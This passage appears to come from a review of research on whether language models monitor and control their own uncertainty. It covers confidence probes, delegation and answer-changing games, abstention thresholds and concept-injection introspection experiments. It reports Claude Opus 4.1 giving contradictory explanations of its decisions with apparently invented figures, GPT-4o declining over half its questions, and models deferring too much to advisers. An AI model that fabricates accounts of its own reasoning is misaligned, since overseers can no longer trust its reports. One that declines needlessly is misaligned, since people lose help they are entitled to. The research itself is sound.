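H(p) is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of their spread, and M is the number of options. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if every option is equally likely. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born and the options are Honolulu, Chicago, New York and Boston:

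| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% Honolulu, 1% each for the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% Chicago, 1% each for the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% each | 0.25 | 0 |

The model in the second row gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Its consistency makes it look as certain as the model in the first row and far more reliable than the model in the third. The third model is only guessing, but it would be right more often than the second.

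Yax and colleagues trained each model, together with a linear probe on its final layer, to predict its accuracy on a question before answering it. This "trained confidence" is the probe's output, not a number the model states. They tested it on topics left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, chosen so that the models would be about as accurate on them as on the training topics. On these questions, the models' stated confidence before training had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), while trained confidence correlated with it at 0.73.

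The improvement had two sources, which makes it less of a success than it appears. In Qwen3.5-9B, confidence on the medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably picked a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the success rate of a random guess. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Across the ten models, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on academic and medical questions, by 0.12 on average, and more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic, by 0.27.

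Yax and colleagues suspected that similarity to the training questions was responsible. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications. Philosophy has no such close relative among the training topics. They checked this in several ways:

- They tested every trained model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but switched to consistency on academic and medical questions. Models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency everywhere.
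- They measured how close each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning to the nearest 100 training questions. The further away a question was, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).
- They followed the models through training. On academic and medical questions, consistency tracking appeared early. Accuracy tracking came later, and only for the questions used in training.
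- They retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network, in case the probe had simply picked up the answer probabilities, which a model computes from its final layer. Consistency tracking survived, while most of the accuracy tracking on arithmetic disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, because the model has learned from examples how well it does on certain topics, as an observer could. They argue that a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, so it may be unable to detect its most consistent errors by reading its own state.

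A good statistical predictor would also produce the consistency result if it had information about how concentrated the probabilities were but not about which option was right. Answers with concentrated probabilities are right more often, so high confidence in them is reasonable, but it fails exactly when the model is consistently wrong.

But the label "first-person" needs more support. Yax and colleagues did not test whether a different model could predict the same consistency from the question alone. The training also left each network unable to answer questions, so a modified copy was predicting the original model's behaviour. The experiments don't show whether larger models, or models that reason in writing, would learn the same two signals.

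### A state about the answer, or about the processing?

The evidence for monitoring is fairly good, at least in Gemma 3. The model's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and they depend on a state that it forms after answering. The evidence for generality is more mixed. Tracking consistency works on new subjects, but it misses the errors that users most need to be warned about. Tracking accuracy can catch such errors, but mainly on questions like those in training.

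A spread of answer probabilities is first-order. A hidden state that varies with that spread may not be about the model, so it isn't enough for second-order representation.

Researchers could look for a state about the model's uncertainty by comparing cases in which its probabilities are equally spread out for different reasons. If someone asks which face of a fair die will come up, the model should give each face the same probability, although nothing has gone wrong in its processing. It may spread its probabilities just as evenly when asked for a date it never learned. A state that tracked only the spread would be the same in both cases, while a state about the model's own processing should differ. The model should also act on that difference, for example by looking up the date but not trying to look up the die roll.

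Interventions could test this further. If researchers flatten the answer probabilities without changing the question, a state that represents their spread should change too. If they then alter that state and leave the probabilities alone, the model should hedge more or check its work while still favouring the same answer. Kumaran came closest to this test by steering Gemma 4 along a direction separate from its token probabilities, which changed how often the model withheld answers. But the steered state could be an early form of the decision to withhold an answer, rather than a representation of uncertainty that the model uses to make that decision.

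## Do models act on their uncertainty when nobody asks them to report it?

A model can have lower confidence in its wrong answers without acting on it, like a student who knows which pages she hasn't learned but doesn't go back to them. So researchers need to test separately for control, meaning whether the model uses its uncertainty to guide what it does.

Such tests can also avoid self-report, which is useful because a model trained on many human descriptions of doubt can write a fitting one whether or not it has detected any uncertainty in its own processing. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapts the animal experiments into two games in which a confidence rating earns nothing. To do well, the model has to use information about itself to choose an action.

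### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question or passes it to a fictitious teammate, and tries to get as many right answers as possible for the team. Ackerman first tested each model alone to find out which questions it could answer. The game prompt then listed 50 other questions and whether the teammate had answered each one correctly. If the teammate had been right 40% of the time, the model should hand over any question it has less than a 40% chance of answering correctly.

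Ackerman tested 17 models released between February 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 3 and GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. The questions were 447 hard multiple-choice science questions from GPQA and 500 short-answer factual questions from SimpleQA. Ackerman also converted each set to the other's format, which made four sets in all.

A model could do well just by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore used *partial correlations*, which measure how closely two things vary together after removing what other variables explain. Those variables were the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters, and either the type of answer or a human rating of difficulty. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

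Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before. The effect was weak: the highest partial correlation was 0.3 out of a possible 1, and few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

Correctness is a rough stand-in for confidence. A model that is sure of a wrong answer acts sensibly when it keeps the question, but that decision lowers its score on this measure. Ackerman therefore also compared the decisions with the entropy, or spread, of the model's answer probabilities in the first test. The partial correlation between the two reached nearly 0.5 in the best model on the multiple-choice sets.

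Visible cues often predicted the decisions at least as well, and the models sometimes used them badly. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those.

The practical test is whether the team gets more right answers than its better member would alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

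### Other explanations

The controls rule out some explanations of the models' success better than others. The partial correlations account for the cues to difficulty that Ackerman measured, but the models could still be using subtler ones. Developers may also have trained a model to know which subjects it is bad at. Ackerman thinks this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because models from several companies succeeded, even on obscure facts that nobody would have prepared them for. That argument is reasonable, but none of the controls rules out this explanation.

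Another explanation is competition between responses, as with the dolphin's three paddles. The model may choose "delegate" just because no single answer is more probable. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first outputs only its decision, and sees the question again if it has chosen to answer. The selected models still generally passed on the questions they were less sure of, though the effect was smaller, so competition between the written answers and the decision can't explain all of the effect. But a weak answer inside the model could still make answering less likely without the model representing it as weak, the same problem that arose with Hampton's monkeys.

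One of several possible reasons for the low scores is a reluctance to delegate, which models may have learned in post-training. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record. GPT-5 was the most extreme case, and OpenAI's models showed a significant bias towards answering in all but one of the tests. A model with this bias may detect its uncertainty well and still answer the question itself.

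The signal may also change between the first test and the game. Models changed their answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer in the game, so their earlier probabilities are an imperfect measure of how sure they were during it.

Or a model may be unable to use the signal. When the prompt allowed it, Claude Opus 4.1 explained its decisions, but the explanations contradicted each other. One put its score on the earlier questions at 22% and another at 64%, although nobody had told it its score. Ackerman suspects that the model adjusted these figures to suit its decisions. The explanations reveal little about how it chose.

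Ackerman also asked models directly how likely they were to get each question right. Compared with their decisions in the game, their replies generally followed visible cues more closely and their answer probabilities less closely. The game is therefore a better test than asking, though it doesn't remove the influence of visible cues.

### The Second Chance Game

In the Second Chance Game, the model gets a question from the first test again. It is told that its earlier answer was wrong, which may or may not be true, and asked for a different one. The prompt doesn't include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid repeating it.

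A model might change its answer just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, which said: "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." The score is the increase over this baseline, as a share of the largest increase possible:

score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers after the neutral prompt and 60% in the game scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Many models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

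A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, picking an option it finds implausible, or making its choices noisier. Ackerman worked out what results each strategy would produce on the multiple-choice questions. A dash means the strategy leads to no clear prediction.

| Strategy | Beats chance on questions it first got wrong | Tends to switch to its original second choice | Spreads its probabilities more than before |
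|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | No | No | – |
| Picking an implausible option | – | No | – |
| Adding noise | – | – | Yes |
| Predicting its own answer and avoiding it | – | Yes | – |

Among the models whose probabilities are available, none with raised scores seemed to choose at random. Most switched to their original second choice, but several also spread their probabilities more widely, so added noise could explain their scores. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had scores that were raised on both sets and that none of the three alternatives could explain.

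These tests don't rule out a simpler explanation. If someone says that an earlier answer was wrong, the most tempting option is probably the wrong one, no matter who chose it. A model that reasoned this way would switch to its second choice without predicting anything about itself. Researchers could check for this by telling the model that the wrong answer came from a different model.

All the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure, which also counts against self-prediction. If a model can predict its own answer, it should find that answer easiest to avoid when it was sure of it.

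The two games ranked the models differently. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate but did best at changing their answers. When Grok 3 delegated a short-answer question, it sometimes added the answer it would have given, which often matched its earlier one. Yet in the Second Chance Game, it gave a different short answer no more often than after the neutral prompt. Grok 3 could apparently produce the answer it would have given, but it didn't use that information when the game required it.

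### Changing an answer after advice

People also use confidence to decide whether to take advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told each model the answer and accuracy rate of a fictitious adviser, described as another model, and let it choose again. In some trials the model could see its own first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". A model has no memory of the first round beyond the transcript, so they could measure its confidence from its token probabilities and then hide its answer from it completely.

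Google's Gemma 3 12B was much less willing to change an answer it could see:

| Share of answers changed | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Adviser disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |

Gemma changed its answer more often when it had been less confident. Part of this effect requires no control, because the software picked answers at random according to their probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 60% would often change on a second draw. The trials with advice are better evidence of control, because the level of confidence above which Gemma kept its answer rose with the adviser's accuracy.

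Kumaran and colleagues compared its reaction with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. In this example, a drop that large would leave it 37% sure, and it would switch. Agreement moved its confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. Gemma also reacted to advice that contained no information. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on a two-choice question is tossing a coin, and the prompt gave 50% as the chance level. Even so, Gemma changed about half of the hidden answers of which it had been 77% sure.

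Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to criticism. That can't explain why models also tend to keep their answers when they can see them. Simple copying doesn't explain this either, because Gemma usually corrected a visible answer when the researchers had replaced it with an obviously wrong one. The tendency disappeared when the researchers said the visible answer came from another model. Similarly, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced its overconfidence.

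This bias depends on the model treating an answer as its own, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge. The transcript labels who wrote each answer, and changing the label alone changes the model's confidence. If the confidence reflected only how likely the answer was to be right, the label would make no difference.

### Having a signal and using it

A model that chooses to answer questions it will get wrong may have no usable signal of its uncertainty, or may have one and not use it. A model that seems appropriately cautious may be following a rule that involves no monitoring. These cases can look alike in a test that only counts how often a model declines.

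Some of Ackerman's models may have had little information about which questions they would get wrong. In the first test, the area under the curve for token probabilities ranged from about 0.5, which is chance, to 0.75, and was generally lowest for the weaker models. A model at 0.5 may still have better information in its hidden states. But if it doesn't, telling it to be careful can only make it decline more questions, not help it choose the ones it would get wrong.

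Other models do use a signal of their uncertainty, at least under favourable conditions. Kumaran and colleagues, who also steered Gemma 3, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice. The second time, they added an option to decline and advised it that it was better to be "safe than sorry". GPT-4o's token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it declined, and their effect was about ten times as large as that of the questions' difficulty or wording. However, GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose only from 64% to 69%.

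When the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, the share of questions it declined ranged from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. But they had built the steering direction from cases that differed in how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining. Steering therefore partly changed the model's tendency to decline directly, so the result is weaker evidence that a separate confidence signal controls declining than the size of the effect suggests.

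Models could also follow an instruction to decline questions when their confidence was below a given threshold, but the wording mattered. GPT-4o declined more often as the researchers raised the threshold, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. With the same prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, but it followed the instruction much better after the researchers rephrased it.

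When a prompt states only the penalty for a mistake, models may hardly adjust at all. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and a loss of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should be at least 91% sure before answering. The models, which included GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose to 100. Telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

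Wang and colleagues then applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 nano's average score from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale adjusted for the penalty. They conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to act on it, but the scores don't quite show this. A program that declined every question would have scored 0, better than any of the models did even with the formula. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, so the formula probably had it decline nearly everything. The improvement shows that the models answered far too often, but not that their confidence could identify the questions worth answering. The Llama 3.1 8B model is a clearer example of an unused signal, since its hidden states showed almost perfectly which questions were unanswerable, yet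 it declined only a quarter of them.

Caution can be just as misleading when a model declines questions without monitoring its own uncertainty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold t. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0, and declining earned t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions on average, but 91% after Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

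With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate at which the models declined by less than one percentage point. Without the line, they declined slightly less often at the higher threshold. Some models even declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stayed the same. The second figure alone therefore doesn't show that the models had understood the rule and were being careful.

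Poor monitoring can't be the only problem, because the models did badly even when Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was right. They only had to compare that number, for example 70%, with the threshold for answering. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04. These were small models, and larger ones may do better. Moon cites an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models declined more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, they still scored worse than if they had declined every question.

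The three cases call for different tests:

| Case | Example | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No usable signal | A model whose token probabilities are no higher for right answers, if its hidden states hold nothing better | No measure of its confidence, including probes, separates right answers from wrong ones |
| A signal that the model doesn't use | Llama 3.1 8B on unanswerable questions | A program that declines the same number of questions, choosing them by the model's own signal, avoids more mistakes |
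| A rule without monitoring | Moon's models with the "I abstain" line | The model declines more or less often with the wording, but hardly responds to the threshold or to its chance of being right |

A fair comparison requires declining the same number of questions, because any program that declines more will make fewer mistakes. In Moon's version of this comparison, choosing which questions to decline by P(True), the probability the model gave to its answer being true, lost fewer right answers than the models' own choices did, but choosing by P(IK), the model's estimate of whether it knew the answer, did not. The results also changed with the method of marking, so they don't settle how much useful information these models left unused.

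### Deciding when to stop thinking

Reasoning models have more opportunities for control because they can check a step, try another method or stop. If they regulated their effort as the student does, they would use more of it where they were unsure.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, did each time they reached a possible answer to problems from five mathematics tests. Over 90% of the reflections that followed ended with the same answer or another correct version of it, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

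A check can be useful even if it changes nothing, since a student who checks a correct answer should end up with the same answer. Kang and colleagues also counted only what happened after a complete answer appeared, so they missed any mistakes that the models caught earlier. Their finding that models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones is more telling, because we would expect the reverse from a model that used its uncertainty to decide how much to check.

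Training may explain some of this checking. When Kang and colleagues trained two small models on worked solutions with six candidate answers instead of one, the models wrote longer reflections and their accuracy rose by about 4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. A phrase such as "let me check that" may therefore be part of a learned style rather than a sign of uncertainty.

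Models may still have information about when to stop. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* that the model kept going after first reaching the right answer in over half of the correct solutions they studied. In one example, it had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452. The researchers then used a search program that follows several lines of reasoning at once and keeps those whose tokens have the highest average probability. On 100 mathematics problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its responses by about a quarter. When one of these lines reached a possible end, stopping was usually the model's most probable next step.

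Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it. The model's probabilities do contain useful information. But the search program compares lines of reasoning and discards the worse ones, which doesn't happen in an ordinary run, so the program supplies much of what Nelson and Narens call control. The result also doesn't show that the model represents its own progress, since a short, correct solution may simply be more probable text.

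Other researchers think that the control is missing altogether. Ha, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, blame overlong reasoning on the lack of an internal mechanism for deciding when to continue, backtrack or stop. *Meta-R1* (2025) adds that reasoning models often change strategy without good reason. As a remedy, Ha and colleagues train a model to alternate between reasoning and deciding what to do next. *MetaCtrl* (2026) instead trains a separate controller to direct the reasoning model to continue, change direction or stop. *Think²* (2026) prompts the model to plan, monitor and evaluate its work, which tripled the number of successful self-corrections.

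Of these, the training by Ha and colleagues comes closest to giving the model control of its own, because in the others a separate controller or a prompt does part of the regulating. But a model that has learned to write "stop here" may have learned only roughly how long solutions of a certain kind usually are. Researchers could test this by changing a number in the model's working just before it would normally stop, without changing the length. A model that monitors its progress should continue until it finds the mistake, while one that follows a rule about length should stop where it did before.

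## Can models notice a concept planted in their activations?

Researchers seldom know a model's internal state well enough to check what the model says about it. Concept injection avoids this problem by letting them set part of that state themselves. They add a pattern representing a chosen concept to the model's activations, the numbers that make up its hidden states, and ask whether the model notices anything. They know which trials included a pattern and which concept it represented, so they can count hits and false alarms.

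### From a vector to a question

Jack Lindsey introduced the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using nine Claude models up to Opus 4.1. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state at one layer, just before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average hidden state for the same request about other words:

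v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all the requests share, such as the fact that a user wants information, and leaves mostly what is specific to bread. The result may still carry other meanings for the model, which Lindsey lists as a limitation.

In the test, Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer, from the line before the question to the end of the reply. Nothing was added on control trials. The prompt was the same on both kinds of trial, so nobody could tell from it whether the vector had been added.

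Naming a planted concept is less impressive than noticing it. A vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the model is discussing, which is why researchers can use such vectors to steer models. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while pushing it towards the word "love". The model might naturally begin "I am thinking about" and finish with the word the push has made most likely. The report would be accurate, and the injection would have caused it, but the model need not have recognised anything before producing the word.

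Saying "yes" requires more than naming the concept, because a vector for bread has no obvious connection with the idea that somebody has injected a thought. The model needs a further step to get from the vector to "yes", such as registering that part of its hidden state doesn't fit the conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls saying "yes" *detection* and naming the concept *identification*, and concentrates on detection for this reason.

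Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it mentioned the planted concept. A model that had already written "bread", for example, could have inferred from that odd word in its own reply that someone had tampered with it.

### One success in five

With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected and correctly identified the concept on about 20% of injection trials. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. The model never reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. Opus 4 did about as well. The other models did worse, and the more capable of them were not reliably better.

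Lindsey warns that even successful replies may include invented details. For example, when researchers injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting and described it as overly intense. Lindsey treats the detection and the topic as grounded in the model's state, and the rest as possible embellishment.

Some vectors were much easier to notice than others. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It noticed random vectors only when they were much larger than the concept vectors it could detect, and even then on just 9 of 100 trials. But at a suitable strength, it noticed reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, about as well as the originals. The words it then claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern, so it could apparently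 detect an injection and make up the content.

Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection itself.

### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, whose internals anyone can inspect. When a concept was injected, between 4% and 54% of Qwen's coherent replies reported detecting it, depending on the layer, as did between 4% and 32% of Llama's. Neither model gave a false alarm, though there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models correctly identified the concept much less often, at most 14%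 of the time in any layer.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. Both models guessed common, concrete and pleasant things regardless of which concept the researchers had injected, whereas a model with partial access to the concept should make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

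On their account, correct guesses come from steering. The injected vector keeps making its own word more likely until, on some trials, that word beats "apple". Three further experiments fit this explanation:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept word. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, and there were still no false alarms.
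- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the reply. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.
- They measured how soon each guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 words with injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

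The models resemble Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who really had preferred one pair of stockings but made up the reason.

### A signal that the model denies

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure. They injected the concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking the model about it. They also wrote the model's first reply in advance, so the injection could not affect its wording. Any remaining trace of the concept had to be in the stored results of the model's earlier processing, which the model uses when it reads new text.

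They then measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". With a plain prompt, an injection raised it only from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document that explained how a model could in principle access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. With the document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Both figures would have risen if the document had simply encouraged the model to say yes. Texts of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less. However, the same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, averaged over injection and control trials, from 75% to 38%, largely because the model now reported an injection on 97% of control trials.

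Qwen's intermediate layers contained a much stronger signal of the injection than its answers did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into token probabilities, as though the network ended there. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last few of the model's 64 layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in the larger models they tested, even on trials where the models denied detecting anything. A test based only on replies can therefore miss a signal inside the model.

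Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked Qwen to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, whose order changed between trials. Under the best prompt, the probabilities in a late layer nearly always favoured "programming" when it was the right answer, and usually favoured "death" and "truth" when they were right. They never favoured "cats" or "bread". This seems to contradict the claim that detection is content-agnostic, because a general sense that something is odd wouldn't be enough to identify one concept out of nine.

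The two findings are compatible, though. If a trace of "death" persists from earlier in the conversation, the matching item on the list may stand out when the model reads it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that results like this show only that an injection's effects persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point.

### A general push towards "yes"

The simplest alternative explanation is that injections make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. This happens in at least one small model. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, which at first seemed to detect strong injections at the earliest layer with 97% accuracy. They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured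 in the raw scores from which it computes its probabilities, rose by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. The two increases matched almost perfectly across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the general shift toward "yes" fully explains the apparent detection.

Larger models pass this control. Lindsey found that Claude did not answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often during an injection. Lederman and Mahowald tried 20 such questions, and injections had little effect on most of them. One exception was a question about whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, which it answered "yes" 23% of the time.

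Factual questions may be too easy a control, because a model has strong grounds for answering "no" to a question about breathing underwater. Lederman and Mahowald therefore kept the format of the original experiment and changed only what the model had to detect. During some injections, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29% of the time, and reported that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims at the same layer and strength. Its apparent detection is therefore probably due in part, but not entirely, to a readiness to agree with strange claims.

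Macar and colleagues have a better answer to the objection, from experiments on Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions, A − B and B − A. If injected vectors triggered detection only by pushing hidden states along some "yes" direction, one of these opposite vectors would push towards "yes" and the other towards "no". Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both directions triggered detection 23% of the time.

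A related worry is that a model with the concept of bread planted in it says "yes" because that answer lets it talk about bread. Lindsey tested this by inviting Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

Even the small Llama model did well on a test where a push towards "yes" could not help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But it did well only when the injection was in the first few layers, where the network has hardly begun to process the words. Injecting a concept there is rather like adding a strange word to the sentence, and a model could find the odd sentence without attending to its own processing.

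### Questions about another model

If a model is detecting something about itself, it should answer differently when the question is about another model. Lederman and Mahowald showed their models a conversation between a researcher and another AI model, and asked whether that other model had received an injection. They then injected a concept into the model reading the conversation. That model had no evidence of an injection in the other model, so it should not have reported one.

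At many layers, the models said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. But at some early layers they said "yes" much more often about themselves, and Lederman and Mahowald at first took this as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states.

Lederman and Mahowald later withdrew that reading. They had asked about another model in a much longer prompt, and when they asked about the model itself in an equally long prompt, those reports became rare too. The difference had apparently come from the length. A shorter prompt about another model produced many more false reports, though often still fewer than the original question did. They think this remaining gap supports direct access, but they are less confident than before because the results vary so much with the prompt.

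A defender could reply that the model may have detected its own disturbance but attributed it to the other system because the prompt mentioned only that one. That would be more than a habit of saying "yes", but the model would still be mistaken about whose state it was, and Zakharova says introspection rules out that kind of mistake.

### Injections and obsessive prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that models may detect something real and ask what it is. In Lindsey's design, the statements "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that can tell only whether its state is unusual would get a perfect score.

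They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they altered nothing inside the model but began the prompt with many lines telling it that it was obsessed with some concept and that nothing else mattered. When models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they often answered "injection" on these trials. Gemma 3 27B gave that answer on 11% of real injection trials and 48% of trials with an obsessive prompt, but never on ordinary trials.

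This result alone is a little unfair to Gemma. The prompt had plainly planted a concept, and "injection" was the closest answer available. Singh and colleagues then offered three answers, including one for a manipulated prompt, and the models still failed to separate the two kinds reliably. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
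|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Used an obsessive prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama's answers contain some information about the source, since they were "injection" more than twice as often after real injections as after obsessive prompts. Most of that difference comes from obsessive prompts after which Llama reported no manipulation at all. When Llama reported a manipulation, its answer was "injection" 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% of the time after an obsessive prompt. The rates varied widely between concepts.

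Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a manipulated prompt changes hidden states too, so a model that confuses one with an injection may have access to its states and be wrong only about what caused them. Their own Qwen model had the same difficulty, doing about as well when the prompt wrongly said that researchers had retrained its weights as when it correctly described an injection. Singh and colleagues largely agree, and say that a genuine monitor could represent its states without knowing where they came from. They reject only the claim that models detect injections as such.

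Singh and colleagues' test may also have been especially hard. For each model, they used the layer at which it detected injections best. In Llama this was layer 2 of 80, where an injection is nearly a change to the input, whereas Lindsey's best results came from much deeper in the network. Repeating the three-way test on a model that can detect late injections would be useful. Lindsey found that Claude could copy out a sentence while separately reporting a word injected over it, which suggests that some models might do better.

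### How an injection overrides "no"

Behaviour alone can't show what models detect, so Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B and used a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to break the later processing into features. They found two groups of features that together explain much of the behaviour.

*Gate* features, in layers 45 to 61, promote the answer "no". They are most active when nobody has injected anything, and many of them also respond to text in which someone answers a question in the negative. The hundreds of thousands of *evidence carriers* are concentrated in the layers just after the injection. Each becomes more active as an injection in its preferred direction gets stronger. Some are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to expressions of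 surprise.

With no injection, the gates are active and the model outputs "no". An injection activates many evidence carriers, which suppress the gates, so the model can output "yes".

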